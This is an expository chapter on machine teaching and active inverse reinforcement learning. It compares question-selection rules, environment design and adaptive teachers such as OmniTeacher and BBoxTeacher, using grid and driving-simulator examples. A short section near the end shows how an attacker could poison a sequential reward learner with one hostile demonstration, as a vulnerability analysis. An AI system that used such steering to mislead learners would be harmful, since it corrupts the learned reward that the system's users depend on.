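SCOT requires a teacher who knows the optimal action in every state. A learner without such a teacher can use active learning, choosing the examples itself by asking a demonstrator what to do in situations where it is unsure. The demonstrator still has to know how to act, but doesn't have to work out which demonstrations would be informative.

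### A threshold on a line

In the earlier example of a cutoff among 1,000 points, a learner that chose its own questions needed about ten, and a teacher needed two examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares both with a learner that sees random examples. With n random points between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is about 1/n, so this learner needs about 1,000 examples to locate the cutoff to within 0.001.

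The differences grow with the accuracy required. To locate the cutoff to within a millionth, the learner needs about a million random examples or 20 questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same rates for an error of ε, 1/ε for random examples and log(1/ε) for chosen ones. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) explains that the teacher needs fewer examples than the active learner because the learner has to explore to find the boundary, while the teacher can guide it there.

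A teacher should also need the fewest examples in IRL. A teacher who knows the reward could give the same demonstrations an active learner would request, leaving out any that would add nothing. If the learner draws the same inferences either way, the smallest teaching set is never larger than the shortest successful list of questions. An active learner is not guaranteed to do better than random demonstrations, because a bad rule for choosing questions can waste every question.

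The teacher's advantage depends on knowing both the target and how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues explain that people who already know the answer may still teach by example because knowledge can be hard to convey directly. A geologist can classify rocks but cannot pass the decision boundary directly to a student, and a person may know the right behaviour without being able to write down the reward weights. Such a person can answer a learner's questions but may struggle to find the starting points where two routes are nearly tied. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the learner, which does not know the target but knows what a good teaching set looks like, coach the teacher with a made-up case. For example, it could explain that a teacher would convey a cutoff of 0.3 by showing a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

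### Three rules for choosing a question

In active IRL, the learner usually picks a state, and the demonstrator responds with either the action they would take there or a complete run from it. Brown and Niekum tested three rules for choosing the state, all of which use the learner's posterior over rewards.

- **Highest action entropy** (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009). The learner asks about the state where it is most uncertain what the demonstrator would do.
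- **Largest expected change in the posterior** (Cui and Niekum, 2017). The learner predicts how much each possible answer would change its beliefs about the reward, and asks for the run with the largest expected change.
- **Highest value-at-risk** (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018). For each state, the learner works out how much return its current policy might lose from there, and takes the 95th percentile of that loss over the posterior. It asks about the state where this figure is highest.

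The test used 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features. Each answer was an optimal run of 20 steps, after which a Bayesian learner acted on the reward it considered most likely. Brown and Niekum compared the three rules with random questions and with SCOT's sequence of demonstrations. The three rules did about equally well at first. With more questions, the entropy rule did no better than random choice, as Lopes and colleagues had found in complex domains. The other two rules did better, and value-at-risk came close to SCOT.

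In these grids, a teacher who knew the reward did little better than a learner with a good rule for choosing questions, whereas in the threshold example the teacher's knowledge reduced the number of questions from ten to two. The type of answer probably explains much of the difference. Each answer about the threshold is a single yes or no, but a run of 20 steps in a grid shows the learner what to do in many states, including some it did not ask about.

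SCOT's sequence also only approximates the best possible one. In the earlier example with six inequalities, SCOT shows three demonstrations where two would do, so a learner that happened to ask for the right two would beat it. A run of 20 steps with four possible actions implies at most 60 inequalities, so under the standard bound for greedy set cover, SCOT's sets could be up to 4.7 times as large as necessary. SCOT also ranks runs by how many inequalities they supply, while the test measured policy loss. A rule that comes close to SCOT could therefore still be some way from the true minimum.

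### How the rules go wrong

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give small examples in which the entropy and value-at-risk rules lead the learner to ask the wrong question. Their example for the entropy rule has two states with two actions each. In the first state, the learner knows which action is better but not whether its reward is 5 or 7. A slightly noisy demonstrator would take that action 99.97% of the time if the reward is 5 and 99.9994% of the time if it is 7. Under the entropy rule, these count as two different policies, so the state has 1 bit of uncertainty. In the second state, the learner does not know which action is better, but the uncertainty is only 0.86 bits, so the learner asks about the first state, where it already knows what to do.

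Ties cause a worse failure in a later rule by Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), which adds up how unpredictable the demonstrator's actions are along a whole run. When several actions are equally good, a noisy demonstrator picks among them at random, so its choice stays unpredictable however much the learner knows. In the exit of the six-cell grid, for instance, all actions are equivalent because the episode is over, so a learner that could ask about the exit would do so forever. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent cannot leave, and a learner using this rule asked about the jail every time. Learners using two new rules found an optimal policy within ten questions in all 16 versions of the grid.

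Choosing questions by value-at-risk can lead the learner to ask about the wrong state. Suppose a choice worth +2 or −2 leads to a second choice worth +10 or −10, and the learner does not know which action is better in either state. The possible loss is larger from the first state because it includes the loss from a later mistake, so the learner asks there. With γ = 0.9, the expected loss after the answer is 9.5, averaged over the two starting states. It would have been 1 if the learner had asked about the second state. This example depends on the demonstrator showing only one action. A complete run from the first state would have shown the better action in both states, which may be one reason the rule performed so well in Brown and Niekum's test.

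The new rules choose the question with the largest expected information gain (EIG). Reward-EIG measures information about the reward. PAC-EIG measures information about where the learner's current policy is wrong, and by roughly how much. These can differ because a learner that already knows to avoid lava does not need the exact penalty to act well. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

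Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations that PAC-EIG needs to reach this standard, the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy demonstrator. The bound is far too loose to use for planning. For a 10×10 grid with four actions, γ = 0.9, a fairly reliable demonstrator (β = 4) and both tolerances at 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In their experiment on 10×10 grids with two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard within 50 demonstrations, and value-at-risk and Reward-EIG did worse. On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, value-at-risk roughly matched the new rules, so it is still competitive unless only a small part of the environment matters.

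### What a change of task can reveal

No question about the six-cell grid can distinguish the weights (−1, −3) from (−1, −100), but a grid with a detour two white cells longer can. In that grid, a demonstrator with the true weights cuts through the grey cell, which implies w₁ ≥ 3.786w₀. The original grid gave w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The two runs do not determine the scale of the weights, but if the white weight is −1, the grey weight must lie between −3.786 and −2.539, which rules out −100.

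A noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, but demonstrations in a single environment can still fail to distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, if the features do not rule shaping out. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which demonstrations from several environments identify the reward up to an added constant. This requires at least two environments that differ enough from each other.

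In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study how quickly a learner can use such variety. The learner acts for the same person in a series of tasks, each with the reward θ + R. The hidden part, θ, covers the person's lasting concerns, such as courtesy to pedestrians. R is the known reward for the current task, such as parking the car.

If the learner can design the tasks, it can turn the problem into the threshold example. Amin and colleagues give the learner an environment in which the person can stay in a state forever or move to a reference state with zero reward. The person stays in state s when θ(s) + R(s) is positive. Suppose θ(s) is −0.3. The person leaves when R(s) = 0, stays when R(s) = 0.5, and leaves again when R(s) = 0.25, so the learner can infer that θ(s) is between −0.5 and −0.25. If θ(s) is known to lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks are enough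 to locate it to within 0.001.

Each task tests every state at once, so the number of tasks, of order log(1/ε), does not depend on the number of states. However, each demonstration must show what the person does from every state, which is much more than a single run shows. Because R is in known units, the learner also recovers the scale of θ, and only a constant added to every state remains undetermined. A teacher who knew θ could again use just two tasks, setting R(s) slightly above −θ(s) everywhere in one and slightly below it in the other. The person would stay in every state in the first task and leave every state in the second.

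*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already given a logarithmic result for a learner that can set the transition probabilities freely. It also showed that greedy selection is optimal up to logarithmic factors for a learner restricted to a fixed list of environments.

### When someone else chooses the tasks

A learner that cannot choose its tasks may need many more corrections. In Amin and colleagues' other setting, an adversary picks each task and the learner proposes a policy. If the policy loses more than ε, the person records a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of possible rewards and uses the one at the centre to choose its policy. Each correction rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around what remains.

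With d unknown reward parameters, this method makes at most 2d(d+1)·log(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 2,080 for ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method makes at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes, roughly 50 in this example. Their adversary tests one parameter at a time and sets R so that the learner has about an even chance of being wrong. A learner that designs its own tasks can test all the parameters together, so its bound does not depend on d.

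The learner can make few mistakes without finding the reward. If the adversary keeps repeating the same task, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while most of θ stays unknown. The bound assumes that each correction shows the person's complete expected behaviour. If the person gives only single runs, the bound grows with 1/ε², and each run must start in the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the usual start might never reach it.

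### Designing environments from the learner's current beliefs

Real learners can rarely build arbitrary tasks, but they may be able to move obstacles or pick from a set of simulators. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner choose the environment in which its current beliefs would serve it worst:

max over T of min over π of E[V\*(R,T) − V(π,R,T)]

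T is an environment, π is a policy, and the expectation is over the learner's posterior on rewards R. V\* is the best possible return and V is the return of π. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected loss, then picks the environment where that loss is largest.

Suppose the learner knows that the white weight is −1 and thinks the grey weight is equally likely to be −3 or −100. In the original six-cell grid, the detour is best either way, so the expected loss is zero and the learner would learn nothing from another demonstration. In the grid with the longer detour, the safest policy still goes round the grey cell, but its expected loss is 0.35 because the shortcut is better if the weight is −3. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration in that grid. Under this rule, the learner also avoids environments where no policy can reach a goal, because missing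 the goal there adds nothing to a policy's loss.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tried the rule in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could change the maze by placing obstacles, and it saw two runs in each version. After three versions, it had located all the goals and nearly all the lava. When the maze was fixed, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. The learner also failed to find all three goals when the obstacles were placed at random, and some of the random mazes had no route to any goal.

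Their tests on continuous control give weaker support for choosing environments carefully. These tests used adversarial IRL, a relative of maximum entropy IRL that trains neural networks. Each learner saw 50 runs, either all in one environment or spread over several. The table gives the average return, with standard errors, in environments that no learner had seen. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

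| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and probably in Swimmer. In the two other tasks, randomly selected environments did at least as well, and most of the improvement over a single environment came from the variety itself. Choosing also takes a lot of computation, since the number of policies the learner has to compute grows with the square of the number of rounds.

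Kleine Buening and colleagues offer no guarantee on how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a guarantee for a learner that picks from a finite list of environments and watches a noisy demonstrator. The learner first cycles through the list, because its early estimates are too poor to show which environments are informative. It then picks the environment where behaviour depends most strongly on the parts of the reward it knows least about.

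After n rounds, the return that the learner loses in its worst environment on the list is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about twice as many rounds. This rate does not depend on the length of the list. In Amin and colleagues' designed tasks, where the person never errs, one more task halves the error. The difference is due to noise, which forces the learner to average over many runs to learn what a flawless demonstrator would reveal in one.

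Villin and colleagues report that, in experiments, their method learned a reward that transfers equally well from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, which included environment design. The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the guarantee still holds with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

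## Adapting each demonstration to the learner's current estimate

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations before the learner has seen any. A teacher who can watch the learner can instead choose one demonstration at a time, as a driving instructor who sees that a student cannot park will spend the next lesson on parking. *Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) gave an algorithm for such a teacher, and Kamalaruban and colleagues published a longer analysis with more experiments in 2019.

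### One step of learning

Their learner is a sequential version of the MCE learner. Unlike the batch version, it receives one demonstration ξ at a time, starting in some state s, and takes one step after each:

w′ = w + η(μ(ξ) − μ(π, s))

Here w is the learner's current estimate of the weights, η is the step size, μ(ξ) is the discounted feature count of the demonstration, and μ(π, s) is the expected discounted feature count of the learner's current policy π from the same starting state s. If the new weights fall outside a ball of radius z, the learner moves them back to its surface. It then solves the soft Bellman equations with the new weights to get a new policy before the next demonstration.

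As an example of one step, suppose that the learner in the six-cell grid starts with weights of (−1, −1) and, to keep the arithmetic short, considers only two routes from each starting cell. From the top right, it can take the detour or the direct route through the grey cell, and its soft policy takes the direct route 80% of the time. The teacher demonstrates the detour, which contains 1.83 more white and 0.72 less grey than the learner expects to accumulate. With a step size of 0.5, the learner adds half of that difference to its weights, which become (−0.09, −1.36). It now takes the direct route only 26% of the time.

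### Steering the estimate towards a target

Kamalaruban and colleagues' omniscient teacher, OmniTeacher, knows the learner's current weights and update rule, and steers the learner towards target weights v. For every starting state, and every run the teacher's policy could produce from there, it calculates where the learner's estimate would land. It then shows the run that would bring the estimate closest to v.

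Writing g for the gap μ(ξ) − μ(π, s), the squared distance after the step is

‖w′ − v‖² = ‖w − v‖² − 2η(v − w)·g + η²‖g‖²

The first term is the distance remaining before the step, which the choice of demonstration doesn't affect. The second term favours a gap that points from the current weights towards the target. The third penalises long steps in any direction, because they can overshoot or move the estimate sideways. When η is small, the second term determines which demonstration is best, and as η grows the third matters more.

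Suppose the target in the grid is (−1, −3), so the squared distance from (−1, −1) is 4. The teacher can show the run from the top right or the one from the bottom right. From the bottom right, staying on the bottom row and turning up through the grey cell take equally many steps, so the learner is undecided between them and the gap is only (0.405, −0.405). The table gives the squared distance after one demonstration.

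| Step size | After the run from the top right | After the run from the bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 3.84 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 4.98 | 2.71 |

With a step size of 0.1, the omniscient teacher picks the run from the top right, which has the larger component towards the target. With a step size of 0.5, it picks the other run, because the run from the top right would also greatly increase the white weight, which is already correct. With a step size of 1, the run from the top right would leave the learner further from the target than before.

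The example also shows that choosing demonstrations to bring the learner's weights closer to the target can conflict with improving its behaviour. With a step size of 0.5, the run from the bottom right leaves the weights closer to the target, but the learner still takes the direct route from the top right 68% of the time. That figure would have been 26% after the run from the top right, so a teacher who cared only about behaviour would have chosen differently.

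The ideal demonstration would have a gap of exactly (v − w)/η, which takes the learner to the target in one step. From (−1, −1) with a step size of 0.5, this demonstration would need to contain 4 units less grey than the learner expects. The learner expects less than one unit, and no run can contain a negative amount, so the teacher has to approach the target gradually. The greedy approach comes from *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), which developed three kinds of teacher for learners that update by gradient steps. The paper studied regression and classification, where a teacher can often construct examples more freely than a demonstrator can construct behaviour.

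### Two convergence results

The agnostic teacher picks a starting state at random and runs its policy from there, without observing the learner. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε² such demonstrations are enough to bring the learner's loss within ε of its minimum, on average. For the omniscient teacher, they prove that on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations bring the learner's weights within ε of the target, under conditions discussed below.

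The logarithm arises because each demonstration removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If each one halves an initial error of 1, ten demonstrations reduce it to below 0.001. For ε = 0.001, 1/ε² is a million. The two results measure different things, so comparing these numbers does not show how large the omniscient teacher's advantage is.

The agnostic result bounds the loss of the average of all the estimates the learner has held. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the demonstrator's actions. A learner can have a low loss while its weights are far from any particular target. In the grid, a learner with weights (−1, −10) takes the detour from the top right 99.9% of the time, so its loss there is about 0.001. With weights (−1, −20), the loss is almost zero. The grey weights differ by 10, but the losses differ by only about 0.001.

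A guarantee on the weights is stronger than one on the loss, since weights close to the target also imply a loss close to the target's. Converting the omniscient result into likelihood would therefore preserve its logarithmic rate. The agnostic result is only weak evidence that learning from random demonstrations is slow, because it is an upper bound. Order 1/ε² random demonstrations are enough, but fewer might be too. Kamalaruban and colleagues also state, without proof, that a teacher with no further information about the learner can do no better than random demonstrations.

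### What the fast rate requires

The logarithmic rate depends on the teacher having demonstrations that push in almost exactly the right direction. Kamalaruban and colleagues split the gap g into a part that points straight at the target and a remainder, which they call the deviation. To guarantee a final error of ε′, the deviation must never exceed

ε′²β² / (4η(4(1 − β)z + 1))

where β is the smallest fraction of the remaining distance that any step covers, η is now the largest step size, and z is the radius of the ball that contains the weights. With ε′ = 0.1, β = 0.5, η = 0.5 and z = 1, the permitted deviation is about 0.0004. In the example above, the better of the two demonstrations has a deviation of 0.4, a thousand times as large.

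The permitted deviation shrinks with the square of the error, but the demonstrations available to the teacher stay the same. With the same values of β, η and z, the smallest final error a teacher can guarantee is 0.49 if its demonstrations deviate by up to 0.01. The theorem therefore guarantees that the teacher can reach a target error in a logarithmic number of steps only if the target is above a limit set by the environment and the teacher's policy.

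The teacher must also know which weights to aim for. The right target is a set of weights under which the learner earns nearly as much reward as the teacher. The teacher's own reward weights are usually the wrong choice because the learner acts on a soft policy, which makes mistakes. With the true weights (−1, −3), a learner choosing between the two routes from the top right would still go through the grey cell 40% of the time. With (−10, −30), it would do so less than 2% of the time. Target weights can therefore be much larger than the true ones, and larger weights require a larger ball, which lowers the permitted deviation. With z = 32, enough to contain (−10, −30), the permitted deviation falls from 0.0004 to 0.00002.

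Kamalaruban and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, the teacher can find a suitable target by generating many runs of its own policy and fitting weights to them as a batch MCE learner would. The number of runs is of order 1/ε², the same as in the agnostic result. For eight features and the reward weights of their car simulator, with γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and a 10% chance of failure, their formula gives about five million runs. The learner sees none of these, so the work moves from the learner to the teacher. A teacher that can calculate its feature expectations exactly, as SCOT does, could fit the target to those instead of sampling runs.

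Two further steps connect the weights to the reward that the learner earns. First, the learner's reward model must be able to represent the behaviour, meaning that some weights within the ball bring its expected return to within ε/2 of the teacher's. Second, the teacher has to convert the theorem's tolerance on return into a tolerance on the weights. In the grid, a tolerance of 0.1 on return becomes about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the weights. Because the dependence is logarithmic, reaching this takes only about 32 halvings of an initial error of 1. But the permitted deviation falls below 10⁻²⁰, which no real demonstrator could achieve. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and the omniscient teacher may work well even where its theorem doesn't apply, so the experiments matter more than usual.

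### The car simulator

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the teachers on a simple driving task. A car travels up a road two cells wide and ten cells long, and at each step it steers left, steers right or goes straight while moving forward. There are eight types of road, which they call lanes or tasks:

| Type | What the road contains |
|---|---|
| T0 | almost no traffic |
| T1 | heavy traffic, with a car in about a quarter of the cells |
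| T2 | stones on the right |
| T3 | cars and stones |
| T4 | grass on the right |
| T5 | grass and cars |
| T6 | grass and pedestrians |
| T7 | a lane reserved for high-occupancy vehicles (HOV), which the driver should avoid |

In the 2019 version, the reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Six describe the current cell: stone (−1), grass (−0.5), car (−5), pedestrian (−10), HOV (−1) and police (0). The other two describe the cell ahead: car (−2) and pedestrian (−5). The experiment used five roads of each type and averaged its results over ten runs. The 2018 version used one road of each type, ten features and 30 runs.

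Before teaching began, the learner trained on demonstrations from T0 to T3, so it could already avoid cars and stones. It still had to learn to keep off the grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of the HOV lane. In both versions, the omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights towards the target much faster than the agnostic teacher did, and the learner's behaviour also improved faster. Kamalaruban and colleagues found a larger advantage on T7 than on T4, and suggest that a teacher's help matters most for skills that the learner rarely sees.

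The simulator's layout supports that explanation and also limits how large the advantage can be. Grass appears in three of the eight types, but the HOV lane appears in only one. If all types are equally likely, an agnostic teacher shows T7 in one of every eight demonstrations on average, and half of its demonstrations are of types the learner has already practised. A teacher who showed only T7 would show it eight times as often. That increase is useful but only a constant factor, so the experiment cannot confirm an exponential gap between the two teachers.

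The teacher that corrected the learner's weights fastest did not always correct its behaviour fastest. The 2019 test included a second teacher, BBoxTeacher, which does not know the learner's update rule and looks for the largest difference in reward. It did better than the omniscient teacher on T7, although it was slower to bring the weights to the target. The grid example shows the same conflict on a smaller scale.

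The 2018 experiments also recorded which type of road the omniscient teacher chose at each step. When the learner had been trained on T0 to T3, the teacher mostly chose roads with grass, pedestrians or the HOV lane. A learner trained on T0 to T5 had only pedestrians and the HOV lane left to learn. For this learner, the teacher began with T7 alone and later added T6. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe this as a natural curriculum from an easier task to a harder one.

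The teacher starts with easy tasks because of the distance rule; the algorithm has no measure of difficulty. Half of the cells in T7 belong to the HOV lane, while only a tenth of those in T6 contain pedestrians. A single run in T7 therefore probably changes the HOV weight more than a run in T6 changes the pedestrian weights, and the teacher chooses the larger improvement first. The same order may not suit a human student, because it depends on this learner's update rule.

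### Ranking demonstrations by difficulty

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, set out to produce such a curriculum without knowing the learner's update rule. They define the difficulty of a demonstration for an agent as one divided by the probability that the agent would choose the same actions. Their teacher shows the demonstration for which the learner's difficulty is highest relative to the teacher's own. Equivalently, it picks the run with the largest value of

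∏ π_T(a|s) / π_L(a|s)

where π_T is the target policy, π_L is the learner's current policy, and the product covers every step of the run. The teacher needs to know how the learner behaves, but not how it will respond to the demonstration.

This rule is closely related to the omniscient one. For an MCE learner in a deterministic environment, Yengera and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio measures how well the gap g points towards the target, up to a term that their derivation treats as constant across demonstrations. Their teacher thus keeps the second term of the squared distance and drops the third, which penalises long steps.

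In the grid, the target policy takes the detour from the top right 60% of the time and the learner takes it 20% of the time, a ratio of 3. From the bottom right, the ratio is about 1.7. The rule therefore picks the run from the top right at any step size. That run is the best choice when the step size is 0.1, but when the step size is 1 it moves the estimate away from the target. Yengera and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming small steps, and they prove under that assumption that expected progress rises with a demonstration's difficulty for the learner and falls with its difficulty for the teacher.

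They also state that the rule reaches the target in on the order of log(1/ε) steps, like the omniscient teacher, but the conditions in their proof make this result almost empty. The proof requires the step size multiplied by the largest possible feature count to be at most ε²β²/4, with β defined as before, and assumes that no demonstration moves the learner towards the target by more than that product. Each step must also cover at least a fraction β of the remaining distance, so that distance can never exceed ε²β/4. For ε = 0.1, the learner would have to start within 0.0025 of the target, which is already 40 times closer than the teacher is meant to bring it. This happens because the proof treats the learner's own feature counts as an error in the demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues subtract those counts first, and their theorem avoids this problem.

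The evidence for the rule is therefore experimental. Yengera and colleagues tested it in the car simulator with a reward that was no longer a weighted sum of the features, because driving in the HOV lane now earned a bonus unless police were present. The MCE learner's quadratic reward model could represent this reward. Their teacher did better than the agnostic teacher and SCOT, which continued with random demonstrations after showing its set. It also did better than two simplified versions that each used only one of the two difficulty scores, and it roughly matched BBoxTeacher, which needs the true reward function.

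It even did better than the omniscient teacher, which performed poorly with a learner that had trained on T0 to T3. With a quadratic reward model, the learner's problem is no longer convex, so different weights can produce equally good behaviour, and moving the learner straight toward one chosen set may take it through weights that produce bad behaviour. Yengera and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Complete knowledge of the learner therefore helps only if the teacher uses it to pursue the right objective.

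In Yengera and colleagues' curriculum, the learner sometimes got worse at types of road it had already mastered, such as heavy traffic, while it was practising new skills. The teacher then went back to those roads, which is not possible with a fixed teaching set. The teacher did not need to see the learner's policy at every step, and the learner at times did slightly better when the teacher saw the policy only once every 40 steps. The researchers suggest that this happens because choosing the best next demonstration doesn't always give the best sequence.

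The idea also works, to some extent, without a teacher. In two navigation tasks, a neural network learned to imitate optimal routes from a large pool of examples, and a formula based on the number of goals and the length of the best route replaced the teacher's difficulty score. The network improved faster with this ordering than with a random one. Using only the learner's difficulty worked about as well, so most of the benefit came from showing the network what it could not yet do. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) likewise presents one curriculum for a teacher with limited access to the learner and another that the learner runs itself. In simulations and with a real robot that learned from a person, learners trained faster with the first curriculum than with a random teacher, and faster with the second than with all the demonstrations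 in one batch.

### Adaptive teaching with comparisons

A teacher can adapt comparisons as well as demonstrations. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) study a teacher who shows the learner pairs of trajectories and says which is better. Each pair rules out a half-space of reward weights, as a demonstrated action does. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the direction of the weight vector, and the teacher picks the pair that rules out the most probability.

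A learner that chooses its own pairs does best by splitting the remaining probability in half, which yields one bit of information per question. The teacher knows which side the true weights are on, so it can always remove at least half of the remaining probability, and often more. Removing three quarters, for example, yields two bits.

In simulations with 10 to 30 features, a learner choosing its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach a set level of accuracy, and a learner with an ideal teacher needed about 0.8. The teacher's advantage at this level of accuracy therefore stays at about a factor of two as the number of features grows, which is much smaller than in the threshold example. The simulations also favored the teacher by allowing pairs that pointed in any direction, whether or not two real trajectories could produce them.

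The advantage depends on the teacher knowing what the learner already believes. Mirenzi and Admoni had four teachers take turns, two rounds at a time, each unaware of what the others had taught. The teachers repeated things the learner already knew, and the number of rounds needed per feature rose from 0.8 to 1.1. A learner that chooses its own questions does not have this problem because it knows its own beliefs.

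Their remedy is for the learner to start each turn by showing the teacher a pair that it can already rank. The learner picks the pair that corrects as much as possible of what it thinks the teacher wrongly believes about it. This reduced the number of rounds needed to about 0.95 per feature. A simpler message summarising the learner's average belief helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

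Mirenzi and Admoni then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a computer teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot learned a more accurate reward with the corrective statements than with the simpler ones or none, but the effects were small, at most 0.3 standard deviations. In the participants' own rounds alone, the robot improved more with corrective statements than with none, but not clearly more than with the simpler ones. The study also included rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but the published analysis leaves them out, so it doesn't show whether human teachers keep the advantage that the simulated ones had.

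*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends SCOT to choose environments as well as types of feedback. It finds that comparisons narrow down the reward most when the teacher can give unlimited feedback, while demonstrations rule out more reward functions per query when the teacher can give only a little feedback.

### Steering a learner in the wrong direction

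Kamalaruban and colleagues point out at the end of the 2019 paper that the omniscient teacher's rule works for any target, including a harmful one. Their fast convergence result suggests that the MCE learner is brittle against poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. They call for a more robust version but did not test an attack.

In the grid, a single run might be enough for an attacker to mislead the learner. Suppose a learner has reached the weights (−1, −3) and takes the detour from the top right 60% of the time. An attacker shows it one run through the grey cell. With a step size of 0.5, the learner's weights move to about (−1.69, −2.73), and it takes the detour only 20% of the time. An attacker can also choose from a wider range of runs than an honest teacher, who is restricted to its own optimal policy, so it may find it easier to push the weights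 in exactly the direction it wants.

This weakness comes partly from the sequential update. The learner keeps its current weights but no record of the demonstrations behind them, so with a constant step size the latest demonstration can undo the effect of many earlier ones. A Bayesian learner that had seen a hundred honest demonstrations would weigh the hostile one against all of them, if it allowed for some mistakes by the demonstrator. A smaller step size would protect the sequential learner to some degree, but it would also learn less from each honest demonstration.

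## Teaching a learner that is hidden, or sees and wants different things

The omniscient teacher knows the learner's current weights and how each demonstration will change them. It also assumes that the learner perceives the features the reward depends on and aims only to imitate. A driving instructor, by contrast, sees only how the student drives, and the student may overlook things the instructor notices or be too frightened to copy a manoeuvre.

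### Testing the learner from time to time

Kamalaruban and colleagues designed BBoxTeacher for a learner whose weights and update rule are hidden. After every B demonstrations, the teacher tests the learner by asking for k runs from each possible starting state. From these runs it estimates how often the learner visits each state-action pair, and it relies on that estimate until the next round of tests. It then shows the run ξ, from starting state s, with the largest value of

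| Σ (f_L(s′,a′) − f_ξ(s′,a′)) R(s′,a′) |

Here f_L is the estimated discounted frequency of the learner's visits when it starts from s, f_ξ is the corresponding frequency in the demonstration, and R is the true reward. Up to a constant factor, the expression equals the difference between the learner's return from s and the demonstration's return. So the teacher demonstrates where the learner seems to lose the most reward, without needing the learner's weights.

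The learner from the earlier example has weights (−1, −1) and considers two routes from each starting cell of the six-cell grid. From the top right, it cuts through the grey cell 80% of the time and loses 0.33 on average. From the bottom right, it enters the grey cell only half the time but loses more each time it does, so its average loss is 0.81. BBoxTeacher therefore shows the run from the bottom right. If BBoxTeacher tests the learner after every demonstration and the step size is 0.5, it chooses this run three times in a row. The learner then cuts through the grey cell from the top right only 44% of the time, although it has seen no demonstration from that corner. Its behaviour there changes because the same two weights determine what it does in every cell.

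In the car simulator, BBoxTeacher moved the learner's weights towards the target much faster than random demonstrations did, and its effect on the learner's reward was close to the omniscient teacher's. However, the learner had to complete 200 test runs for every five demonstrations, because Kamalaruban and colleagues set both B and k to 5 and the simulator had 40 starting states. The teacher also tended to show the same type of road five times in a row, because its estimate of the learner did not change between tests.

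### A mistake that demonstrations cannot correct

Kamalaruban and colleagues then gave BBoxTeacher a learner that could not represent the true reward. They used five road types, including a new one, T8, which has an HOV lane with police in some places. Driving in the HOV lane now earned a reward of 1, or a penalty of 5 if police were present. A linear reward gives police the same weight in either lane, so it cannot express a penalty that applies only in the HOV lane.

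Neither BBoxTeacher nor the agnostic teacher made any progress on T8 with this learner, and BBoxTeacher did worse over all the roads combined. BBoxTeacher kept choosing T8 because the learner's loss there stayed large, while the agnostic teacher also showed the other roads. The learner had already practised on three of those, but it still had to learn to avoid the grass on T4. When Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a quadratic reward model, which can represent combinations of features, it learned faster from BBoxTeacher than from random demonstrations.

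The same thing happens in the grid if the learner cannot tell grey from white and has a single weight of −1 for all cells. From the bottom right, its two routes pass through equally many cells. The teacher's run along the bottom row therefore passes through as many cells as the learner already expects, so the weight does not change and the loss stays at 0.81. From the top right, the loss can never exceed 0.41, so BBoxTeacher never demonstrates from there. A demonstration from there would have reduced the learner's use of the direct route from 80% to 65%, and an agnostic teacher would eventually have given one.

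In BBoxTeacher's own tests, the loss does not shrink after repeated demonstrations, which is evidence that something is wrong. Its rule uses only the size of the loss, not whether earlier demonstrations reduced it. A teacher that tracked progress could at least move on to another road.

### One test run for each demonstration

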